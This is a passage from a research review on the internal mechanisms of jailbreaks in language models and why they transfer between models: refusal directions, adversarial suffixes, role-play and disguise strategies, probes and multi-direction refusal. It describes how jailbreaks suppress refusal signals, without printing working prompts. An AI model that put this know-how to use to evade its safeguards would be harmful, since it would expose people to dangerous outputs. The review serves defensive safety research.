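$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_i + \beta_2 \Delta_{ij} + \beta_3 \delta_{ij} + \cdots$$

The omitted terms are the products of each pair of measurements, along with adjustments for requests and suffixes that succeed unusually often or rarely. The researchers rescaled each measurement to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coefficients easier to compare. "n.s." marks those that are not statistically significant:

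| Suffixes made on | Suffixes tried on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) |

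Within each of the four models, a larger push is associated with a higher chance of success. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 3 in Llama 3.2 ($e^{1.06}$) and by about 37 in Llama 2 ($e^{3.61}$). Even with this increase, an average suffix on an average request in Llama 2 would have only roughly a 2% chance of success, up from about 0.06%.

Refusal connectivity has a significant effect in three of the models, where suffixes are less likely to work on requests that activate the refusal direction more strongly. When Ball and colleagues examined each measurement alone, the effect was significant only in Vicuna. A possible reason is that success depends on the activation that remains along the refusal direction once the suffix is present, which equals the connectivity minus the push. High connectivity should then make a jailbreak less likely to work only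 when one compares suffixes with equal pushes. The signs of the coefficients fit this explanation.

The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. On its own, it predicted success in all four models, but its coefficient became negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 when the regression also included the push. Some of its apparent effect must have come from the push, because suffixes with a large push also tend to have a large shift.

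The three measurements and their products account for 50% to 69% of the variation in Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2 but only 19% in Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues measured similarity in meaning between requests with both the model's own activations and a separate model built to compare sentences. This similarity had a positive and statistically significant effect in every case, but it never explained more than 5% of the variation.

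These are correlations, so the researchers ran two causal checks. First, they reworded requests and found that success rates tended to fall when the new wording activated the refusal direction more strongly. The correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2), and rewording also changes other things about a request. Second, they altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift, and each change could produce more successful suffixes. This supports a causal role for both the push and the shift, but changing the suffix also changes other things, so the check does not isolate the effect of the refusal direction.

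### Evidence from one pair of models

Most of this evidence is about transfer between requests within a single model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues tested only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, with 9,900 combinations in each direction.

Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. For suffixes moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the regression results were much the same as for Qwen's own suffixes. Success was more likely with a larger push and less likely with higher refusal connectivity. For suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no measurement had a significant effect. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which left little variation for the regression to explain. The null result is therefore not evidence that the push is irrelevant in Llama 3.2, where it predicted success for the model's own suffixes.

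A difference in resistance could explain the one-way pattern, since Qwen was the easiest of the four to jailbreak with its own suffixes and Llama 3.2 was much harder.

The regressions also don't test whether the same suffixes push hardest in Llama 3.2 and Qwen, which would be the most informative comparison about a shared mechanism. Each regression uses a single push value for each combination of request and suffix, so it can show that successful suffixes come with a large push, but not how a suffix's push compares between models. If the same suffixes pushed hardest in both, that would suggest that the two models' refusal mechanisms respond to the same features of a suffix. Suffixes could still transfer without this match, whenever they happened to push hard enough in the second model.

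### Heads that promote refusal or agreement

Studies of individual components show in more detail how jailbreaks affect refusal. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied seven jailbreak strategies to five models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B.

He and colleagues first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a prompt is harmful. On plain requests to Llama 2 7B, the probes approached 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer. They classified most jailbreak prompts as safe in roughly the first ten layers, but in later layers their classifications depended on the jailbreak strategy. The results from the early layers are hard to interpret because the probes had not yet reached full accuracy on plain requests there. He and colleagues also caution that a probe's accuracy does not show that the distinction affects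 whether the model refuses.

They then looked for the attention heads that do most to make the model choose a word of refusal over a word of agreement, or the opposite. In Llama 2 7B, one head stood out for refusal and another for agreement. The table gives each head's average activity on different prompts, scaled so that 1 is the average on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on plain harmless requests for the agreement head.

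| Prompt to Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Plain harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Automatically evolved role-play (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Encrypted request in a coding task (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Request embedded in another task (ReNeLLM) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
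| Automatically varied templates (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The figures from He and colleagues do not quite support their conclusion that every jailbreak strategy suppresses refusal components and strengthens agreement components. In Llama 2 7B, adversarial suffixes and PAIR prompts left the refusal head as active as a plain harmful request did, while making the agreement head almost fully active. Across the five models, the refusal head kept at least 95% of its usual activity in 8 of the 35 combinations of model and strategy.

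This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that suffixes lower activation along the refusal direction. Many components contribute to that direction, so total activation along it can fall while one head stays active. Arditi and colleagues also chose heads by their contribution to the refusal direction, whereas He and colleagues chose them by their effect on particular output words. But a jailbreak might also leave the refusal signal largely in place and outweigh it with a stronger signal for agreement.

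Prompts that scored as safer on a probe also tended to produce more activity in the agreement components relative to the refusal components, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 in the five models. Some correlation is expected from the method alone, because the researchers identified the components with words they had chosen using the probes' directions.

Measurements taken just before the reply can also miss later changes in refusal activity. In some cases, the model began with a refusal and then answered anyway. The researchers tracked the refusal head token by token for one such AutoDAN prompt. The head was strongly active while the model wrote its refusal and became inactive before the harmful answer. A jailbreak can therefore succeed even when refusal activity is high at the start of the reply.

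The main refusal and agreement heads had the same positions in Vicuna 7B as in Llama 2 7B, and the two 13B models also matched each other. Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning Llama, so the match suggests that models with a common ancestor can keep the same refusal components through different later training. This fits the explanation that jailbreaks transfer because of shared ancestry. All five models belong to the Llama family or were built from it, so the study cannot show whether unrelated models have corresponding heads, although He and colleagues describe the mechanisms as independent of the model.

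### A jailbreak traced in a Claude model

Developers can make such measurements on their own closed models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces one partly successful jailbreak in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers represented the model's computations using features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text or idea. They then drew attribution graphs, which show how much each feature contributed to a particular output token.

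When a user asked directly how to make a weapon, features for the weapon combined with the request to activate features for making that weapon. These activated more general features for harmful requests, which led to a refusal. The jailbreak hid the weapon's name in a word puzzle. Claude solved the puzzle through several separate operations, each contributing part of the answer. It did not represent the whole word internally before writing it, so nothing in its activations could identify the request as harmful at that stage.

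Even after the word appeared in the reply, Claude did not immediately refuse. It gave a small amount of harmful information and then refused at the start of the next sentence. Before that, the two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their usual activity. The researchers suspected that the model had not yet connected the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making the weapon, which activated the harmful-request features and could produce an immediate refusal. Activating more general features for the weapon never made refusal the most likely outcome and raised its probability to 6% at most.

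The low refusal activity in this case came from the model's earlier failure to recognise what the user was asking. The intervention is good causal evidence for this, although the researchers had to activate the missing feature at ten times the strength it naturally reaches later. Their graphs also leave out how the model's attention patterns form and why some features stay inactive, both of which seem important here.

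The same work examined refusals more broadly, using 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently contributed to refusal, in several loose groups, which suggests that refusal in Claude involves more than a single direction. Features for particular dangers responded mostly to ordinary pretraining text, while the general harmful-request features responded mostly to conversations with an assistant. When the researchers learned features from pretraining text alone, they found very few connected with refusal. They suggest that the model learns about many separate dangers in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general response. If other models develop the same way, two models could share representations of danger from pretraining but differ in how those representations lead to refusal.

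In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) studied a similar prompt that disguised the same word differently and failed as a jailbreak. They had expected it to come close to working, but Claude seemed to refuse it more often than the direct request. The features for making the weapon did not appear to contribute to this refusal. Claude also refused a harmless version of the request, and its reply wrongly implied that the user had asked for something dangerous.

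Chen and Lindsey speculate that the disguise resembled jailbreaks that Claude had learned to refuse in training, but they could not confirm this from the graph. Both refusals passed through harmful-request features, but something different activated those features in each case. A jailbreak that blocks one route to refusal may therefore fail on a model that refuses the same prompt by another route. The Anthropic researchers say that jailbreaks are often specific to one model and probably work through different mechanisms.

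### Whether the drop causes compliance

These results don't show whether a drop in activation along the refusal direction causes the model to comply or merely accompanies some other change that does.

Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction is usually enough to make a model comply. If a model depends on this direction to refuse, any prompt that gets past refusal will probably lower activation along it, whatever method the prompt uses. Finding this drop in many models is therefore only weak evidence for a shared refusal mechanism over the other explanations.

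Adding the direction back to a jailbroken model is not a decisive test either. Adding it can make a model refuse even a question about yoga, so it might restore refusal after a jailbreak that worked in an entirely different way. Reversing only the changes that the jailbreak made is more informative.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, did this for role-play prompts in three families of models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both into the same role-play. The difference between the two average activations, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, shows how clearly the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests within the role-play. The corresponding difference for plain requests, $\mathbf{r}$, provides the standard of comparison:

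$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}$$

A value near 1 means that the model distinguishes the requests in the role-play as strongly as it does plain requests, and a value near 0 means that little of that distinction remains. Both prompts contain the role-play, so this method largely cancels its general effects on the activations, but the suffix push has no such control for the general effects of the suffix.

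When a role-play overcame refusal, the distinction remained strong at the tokens of the request but weakened at the tokens that open the reply. This may help to reconcile two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found that suffixes caused a large drop along the refusal direction, but they note that another 2023 study, by Andy Zou and others, found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if a jailbreak leaves the model's recognition of harm intact but prevents it from affecting the reply.

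Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed some of the changes. In one experiment, they shifted the activations at the start of the reply to undo the average change that part of the role-play had caused. In another, they replaced those activations with the ones the model had produced for the same request without that part. Reversing selected changes restored refusal. They chose the settings on one set of requests and tested them on others, which makes it less likely that the edits worked only on particular prompts. These results are the clearest evidence that the internal changes help cause compliance, at least for role-play. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) is also based on the idea that a jailbreak works by suppressing one refusal signal, and it trains Llama 3 8B to have several directions that can each produce refusal.

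Attempts to reverse jailbreaks by changing individual features have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took four successful attacks and, for each one, switched off the three features whose activation had increased most compared with the plain request. This did not restore refusal in any of the four cases. The paper concludes that successful jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, so others compensate when a few are disabled.

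Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, had more success with a different method. They estimated how much each feature at each token affected the first word of the reply, then set the most important one back to its value for the plain request. They repeated the estimate after every change, because each change can alter the importance of the other features. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of six to eight changes in the early layers restored the opening of a refusal. Gemma 3 27B needed about nine, and only in its later layers. The researchers mostly judged refusal by the first word alone, which can be misleading.

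The two experiments' results may differ because their methods did. The attribution-graph experiment only removed features that the jailbreak had strengthened, and it selected them by how much they had increased, not by how much they affected the reply. Kumar and Ahuja could also restore features that the jailbreak had suppressed.

Both kinds of change mattered in one case they examined closely, a prompt that told Llama to act as though it were in a special developer mode. They restored refusal with only two changes in a middle layer, strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless requests for computer code. The jailbreak had apparently made the request look less harmful and more like ordinary programming. A measurement along the refusal direction alone might record these two effects as a single drop.

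## Activation comparisons between kinds of jailbreak

A jailbreak may work because the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful, or because it recognises the harm and complies anyway. Either failure could appear as a drop in activation along the refusal direction. If all jailbreaks act on one mechanism, that would explain transfer simply, since any two models with the mechanism would tend to be vulnerable to the same prompts. If they act on several, role-play prompts and adversarial suffixes might transfer for different reasons.

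### Reversing one jailbreak with another's vector

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) argue for a common mechanism. They collected 352 harmful requests and 26 types of jailbreak, including role-plays, demands for a particular format and adversarial suffixes. They tested four models that were easy to jailbreak (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) and three Llama models that were harder.

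For each type of jailbreak that worked on a model, they ran the same requests with and without it. They then averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the instruction, using a middle layer:

$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left(\mathbf{a}(x_j) - \mathbf{a}(x)\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation for the plain request $x$, and $\mathbf{a}(x_j)$ is the activation for the same request with jailbreak $j$. The result, $\mathbf{v}_j$, is the jailbreak vector for that type.

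The researchers then took jailbreaks that had already succeeded and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. If two types of jailbreak work in the same way, subtracting the vector from one should also stop the other from working. A random vector of the same length served as a control. Without subtraction, the success rate is 100% by definition. The table shows the average success rates after subtraction. For the last column, the researchers first removed each jailbreak vector's component along a harmfulness direction, which they had computed from harmful questions and harmless rewordings of them.

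| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85% | 3% | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57% | 14% | 35% |

Jailbreak vectors restored refusal in nearly every case, even when the vector came from a very different type of jailbreak. The vector from gibberish suffixes reversed every successful jailbreak in the three models where the researchers tried it. The least effective vector on Vicuna 13B, which came from prompts asking for an encyclopedia article, still reduced the jailbreak success rate to 13%. Adding jailbreak vectors to the activations also made models comply more often than adding random vectors did.

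The Llama results are less informative because they cover only 37 to 50 attempts per model and two or three types of jailbreak. With so few types, a large part of each average comes from using a vector against the type of jailbreak it was derived from.

The last column suggests that much of the vectors' effect comes from restoring the model's perception of harm. Without the harmfulness part, the vectors worked much less well in every model except MPT 7B, where removing it made almost no difference. The jailbreaks had also lowered activation along the harmfulness direction much less in MPT 7B than in the other models.

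Another exception is a role-play prompt that has the model play an evil confidant. It worked on about 96% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B but weakened the model's representation of harmfulness comparatively little. Prompts asking for a poem were among those that weakened this representation most, but they worked on only 30% to 63% of requests, depending on the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery conclude that suppressing the representation of harmfulness is a central shared mechanism but not the only one.

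### What the reversals show

Subtracting a jailbreak vector, like adding back the refusal direction, might restore refusal regardless of how the jailbreak worked. In most of the models, jailbreak vectors point partly away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one makes the model represent the request as more harmful. The researchers confirmed that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse even harmless questions.

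Subtracting jailbreak vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B, the model in which the reversals worked best. The comparison with random vectors shows that disturbing the model's activations does not by itself explain the results, but it leaves open whether the subtracted vectors match what caused each jailbreak.

The similarity between the vectors also has more than one reasonable interpretation. Their average cosine similarity (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction) was between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four easier models, which Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery call moderate to high. Joad and colleagues found typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, and described the directions as distinct. A similarity of 0.5 is far above chance, because two random vectors in a space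 with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. But it corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

Most of the jailbreaks add instructions to a request, so some of the similarity may come from the added instructions rather than from jailbreaking. The two control vectors, which were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, represented happiness and the difference between English and Italian requests, and neither involved added instructions. A vector from harmless instructions of similar length, or from instructions that fail to jailbreak the model, would have been a better control.

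Joad and colleagues also show that tests that add or subtract vectors can miss differences between kinds of refusal. Their 11 directions came from refusals of harmful requests, of requests the model is unable to fulfil and of questions with missing information, among others. Adding any of them made the model refuse more, with much the same increase in mistaken refusals. But when they used sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many separate features, they found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to particular kinds.

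The reversals show that the model could still refuse after each of these jailbreaks if it received the right internal signal, so the jailbreaks had left the later steps of refusal largely intact. But the jailbreaks could have blocked or weakened that signal in different ways.

### Predicting which prompts will succeed

Kirch and colleagues found contrary evidence using linear and non-linear probes on a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts. The probes predicted success well for familiar jailbreak methods but often failed on new ones.

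A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe predicts success whenever $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ is above zero, so it can use only one direction, $\mathbf{w}$. A non-linear probe can learn more complicated rules. It could learn, for example, that a jailbreak succeeds only when two features occur together. The study's main non-linear probe computed eight weighted sums, replaced any negative sum with zero, and combined the results. The study also tested a small transformer as a probe.

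The researchers trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful jailbreak methods and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Linear probes averaged 41% accuracy on the left-out method for Qwen 2.5 7B, 47% for Gemma 7B, 62% and 64% for two Llama models, and 79% for Ministral 8B. Non-linear probes, which can learn more complicated rules, did about equally well overall.

The probes may have mostly learned to recognise particular methods. On Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median method worked only 4% of the time, while the best worked 35% to 40% of the time. A few methods therefore accounted for most of the successes, and a probe could score well just by recognising them. On Ministral 8B, the median was 26%, so the successes came from a wider range of methods, and probes generalised best on this model. But Ministral also had no explicit safety training, which may have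 made its failures more alike.

A probe can find a feature that matters for every method and still fail on a new one. Suppose its scores ($\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$) range from −2 to 2 on familiar methods, and prompts with higher scores succeed more often. A new method surrounds every request with the same long text, which raises every score by 3. All the scores are now positive, so the probe predicts that every attempt will succeed. If only 40% do, its accuracy is 40%, which is worse than guessing. Yet prompts with higher scores might still succeed more often. Accuracy can't distinguish such a shift in scores from a real difference in mechanism, but a measure of how well the probe ranks the prompts could.

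Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide changes to the models' activations while the models read and answered 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. With the main non-linear probe, pushing the activations towards jailbreak success raised average compliance from 21% to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 5%. Linear probes had smaller effects, raising compliance to 28% and lowering it to 15%. This suggests that the probes had learned something fairly general that was not tied entirely to the wording of particular jailbreak methods.

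Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not capture. Their results are stronger evidence against a simple universal predictor of jailbreak success than against a common mechanism.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A clearer argument for several mechanisms comes from work that separates the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. The second position is close to where Arditi and colleagues looked for the refusal direction.

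At the end of the template, activations clustered by what the model did next. Activations for a harmful request that the model accepted were close to those for harmless requests that it accepted. At the end of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and compared it with the refusal direction.

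Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

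The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction might simply have made that word more likely. A commenter on the researchers' online write-up pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly encodes a signal for producing refusal words, and that its effect depends on the context.

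For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was generally low, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. This may explain why the evil-confidant role-play worked on Qwen1.5 14B without lowering measured harmfulness much. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured activations at the last token of the instruction, so they could have missed the effect of a jailbreak that acted mainly at the template tokens.

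Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two directions to compare three jailbreaks in Llama 3.1 8B. These were a role-play persona (DAN), a request rewritten by another model (PAIR) and a request disguised as a programming task (CodeAttack). Among successful jailbreaks, each had its own pattern at layer 27 of 32:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
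|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play persona | High | Low | Strong |
| Rewritten request | Low | High | Strong |
| Programming task | Low | Low | Moderate |

Plain harmful requests had high values on both directions, and harmless requests had low values. The programming task was close to the harmless requests before the reply began. The signals partly returned while the model was writing harmful content, which fits the earlier finding that a model can recognise harm in its own reply and continue anyway. The values for the reply come from the token where each signal peaked, so they may overstate how steadily the model recognised the harm.

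The rewritten requests are the most surprising case because they succeeded despite high activation along the refusal direction. He et al. found something similar in Llama 2 7B, where the main refusal head was as active for rewritten requests as for plain harmful ones. Apparently, a jailbreak can work without a low refusal signal just before the reply.

Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both directions together on harmful requests. If a jailbreak suppresses only one signal, the other should still produce a refusal. Success rates fell from 47% to 6% for rewritten requests and from 66% and 25% to 1% for two other readable jailbreaks, but only from 35% to 29% for the programming task, which suppressed both signals. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar.

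This matches the prediction, but it does not show that linking the two signals caused the result. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also greatly reduced the success rate of rewritten requests in Llama, to 5%, while the success rate of the programming task rose to 46%. The difference between the jailbreaks after both kinds of training could come from the suppressed signals, or from the lack of harmful requests written as code in the training data.

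### Refusal with more than one direction

Refusal may be more complicated than a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation rather than by subtracting averages. They required that adding more of a direction make the model refuse more often, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

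In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found whole regions of directions that met these requirements. Each region is a cone, made up of all the combinations of a few perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ with weights that are not negative:

$$\mathbf{r} = \lambda_1\mathbf{b}_1 + \lambda_2\mathbf{b}_2 + \cdots + \lambda_N\mathbf{b}_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \mathbf{r} \neq \mathbf{0}$$

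With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The project's web page, *The Geometry of Refusal in LLMs*, reports that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seem to have cones with more dimensions.

Several directions that each control refusal can belong to one mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. Suppose a component in layer 12 reads activation along one direction and uses it to write to a second, perpendicular direction. Removing the first direction then weakens the second as well. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing one direction leave the model's use of the other unaffected across layers. They found refusal directions that also met this condition, which is much stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than perpendicularity alone.

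More recent results suggest one direction may not be enough to control refusal in some newer models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trained a flexible classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and took the directions along which its output changed fastest. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to plain harmful requests after Winninger removed different numbers of directions. The second column of results uses the older difference-in-means method.

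| Model | Unaltered | One direction (difference in means) | One direction (new method) | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the two largest models, so general damage to the models does not explain the increases. The first direction still mattered most, since removing only the others was much less effective. When Winninger added each direction to Qwen 3 8B on harmless requests, only the first clearly produced refusals. The second soon made the model write nonsense, and the rest had little effect. The extra directions may therefore support refusal without being able to trigger it.

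Size alone probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Arditi and colleagues made models of up to 72 billion parameters refuse less by removing one direction. Unlike those models, the Qwen 3 models reason at length before answering, which may give them more opportunities to refuse. Winninger's results also seem to conflict with *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, where removing one direction reduced refusal in Qwen 3 8B. This may be partly because Winninger counted only replies containing harmful information, and a model can stop refusing but still give a useless answer. Winninger considers the difficulty of measuring refusal the study's main problem. The study also covers only Qwen models.

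Recent evidence also suggests that one direction captures most refusals of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's refusals across several tasks, such as translation and rephrasing. Removing one direction reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Its mistaken refusals of harmless requests were more varied, and their directions depended on the task. Studies that mix the two kinds of refusal may therefore find more directions than a jailbreak needs to overcome.

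Joad and colleagues found a similar division. Removing the direction for harmful requests nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as missing information or missing abilities. Safety refusals are the relevant ones for jailbreak transfer.

### A model trained to have several refusal directions

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* directly compares how different jailbreaks affect several directions at once. The researchers first measured a single refusal direction in ordinary models. Six kinds of jailbreak, including suffixes, rewritten requests and persuasion, all lowered activation along it, by up to 83%. This looks like a common mechanism, although the drops could have different causes.

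They then trained Llama 3 8B to refuse in more than one way. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, removed it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. Five of these directions were clearly more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The table shows how much different jailbreaks lowered the model's activation along these five.

| Jailbreak | First two directions | Other three directions |
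|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| Evolved role-play (AutoDAN) and rewritten request (PAIR) | 53–58% | 25–45% |

The suffixes had a small effect on all five directions, while the readable jailbreaks had a large effect on two and a moderate effect on the other three. Cosine similarity with each direction was about 0.075 on plain harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. A 55% drop lowers it from 0.075 to about 0.034, close to the harmless level, while a 12% drop lowers it only to 0.066.

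An ordinary model may not have anything like these five directions, since the researchers trained this one to develop them. Nearly all the jailbreak attempts also failed, with success rates of 1% for suffixes, 0% for AutoDAN and 1.5% for PAIR, so the measurements show how each method affects the model but not what makes a jailbreak succeed. AutoDAN had not worked on the original Llama 3 8B either, so its large effect on the first two directions is weak evidence about its ability to overcome refusal. Still, the different patterns are hard to explain if all jailbreaks reduce a single signal by different amounts.

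### How far the results can be reconciled

Part of the disagreement comes from which layers researchers measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and separated in later layers. Jailbreaks that look different at layer 27 could therefore look much the same in the middle of the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used middle layers, and found in Qwen1.5 14B that their vectors worked much less well in early and late layers.

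The results are mostly compatible if recognising harm normally leads to refusal through steps that many requests share, and jailbreaks interfere with this process at different points. Restoring a strong harm signal would then reverse many jailbreaks, as Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery found. A probe trained on one kind of interference could still miss another, as Kirch and colleagues found. Extra refusal directions would make the later steps more redundant without changing the overall explanation.

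Rewritten requests remain a problem for this account. The fail-closed study found that they lowered activation along the refusal direction in ordinary models, while Chua and colleagues found that activation stayed high when the rewritten requests succeeded. The fail-closed study averaged over all layers and included failed attempts, whereas Chua and colleagues looked at successes in one late layer. Either difference might explain the conflict, but nobody has measured the same prompts both ways. The account also doesn't explain why jailbreak vectors in MPT 7B reversed other jailbreaks almost as well without their harmfulness component.

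This makes a shared refusal mechanism a less complete explanation of transfer. If jailbreaks differed only in how strongly they suppressed one common signal, a model that resisted the stronger ones should also resist the weaker ones. In tests by Wei and colleagues, however, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were each vulnerable to a kind of prompt that rarely or never worked on the other. Two models can have similar final steps of refusal and still differ in which prompts prevent those steps from starting.

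## Comparisons of internal representations across models

If a common refusal mechanism explains only part of jailbreak transfer, the rest may come from more general similarities between models, such as how they represent any prompt, harmful or not. Angell and colleagues tested this by measuring how similarly pairs of models represent harmless prompts, then checking whether jailbreaks transfer better between the more similar pairs. Two later studies compared how models represent refusal by translating a refusal direction from one model's activation space into another's.

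### Scoring jailbreaks on 20 models

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

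From the ten scores $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ they computed two numbers for each prompt and model:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max(s_1, \dots, s_{10})$$

If a model refuses nine times and then gives a reply that scores 0.9, the jailbreak's strength is 0.09 and its success is 0.9. Strength measures how reliably a jailbreak works, while success measures the worst reply it produced. For nearly one prompt in five, scores ranged from 0 to 1, so testing only one reply could easily have been misleading.

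For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, counting a success of at least 0.5 as a working jailbreak. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target had a higher strength on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates the two groups perfectly.

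The AUROC can be high even when few prompts transfer. If only 100 of the 10,329 prompts worked on a resistant target, and these were the 100 strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though about 99% of the prompts failed. The measure is therefore largely unaffected by differences in how weak the targets are, which complicate most tables of transfer rates. However, differences between prompts can still affect it. If role-play prompts work better than ciphers on every model, a prompt's strength on any source will help predict its success on any target, however different the two models are internally.

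The researchers also averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer, because their similarity measure is symmetric. This hides one-way patterns like the one Ball and colleagues found between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

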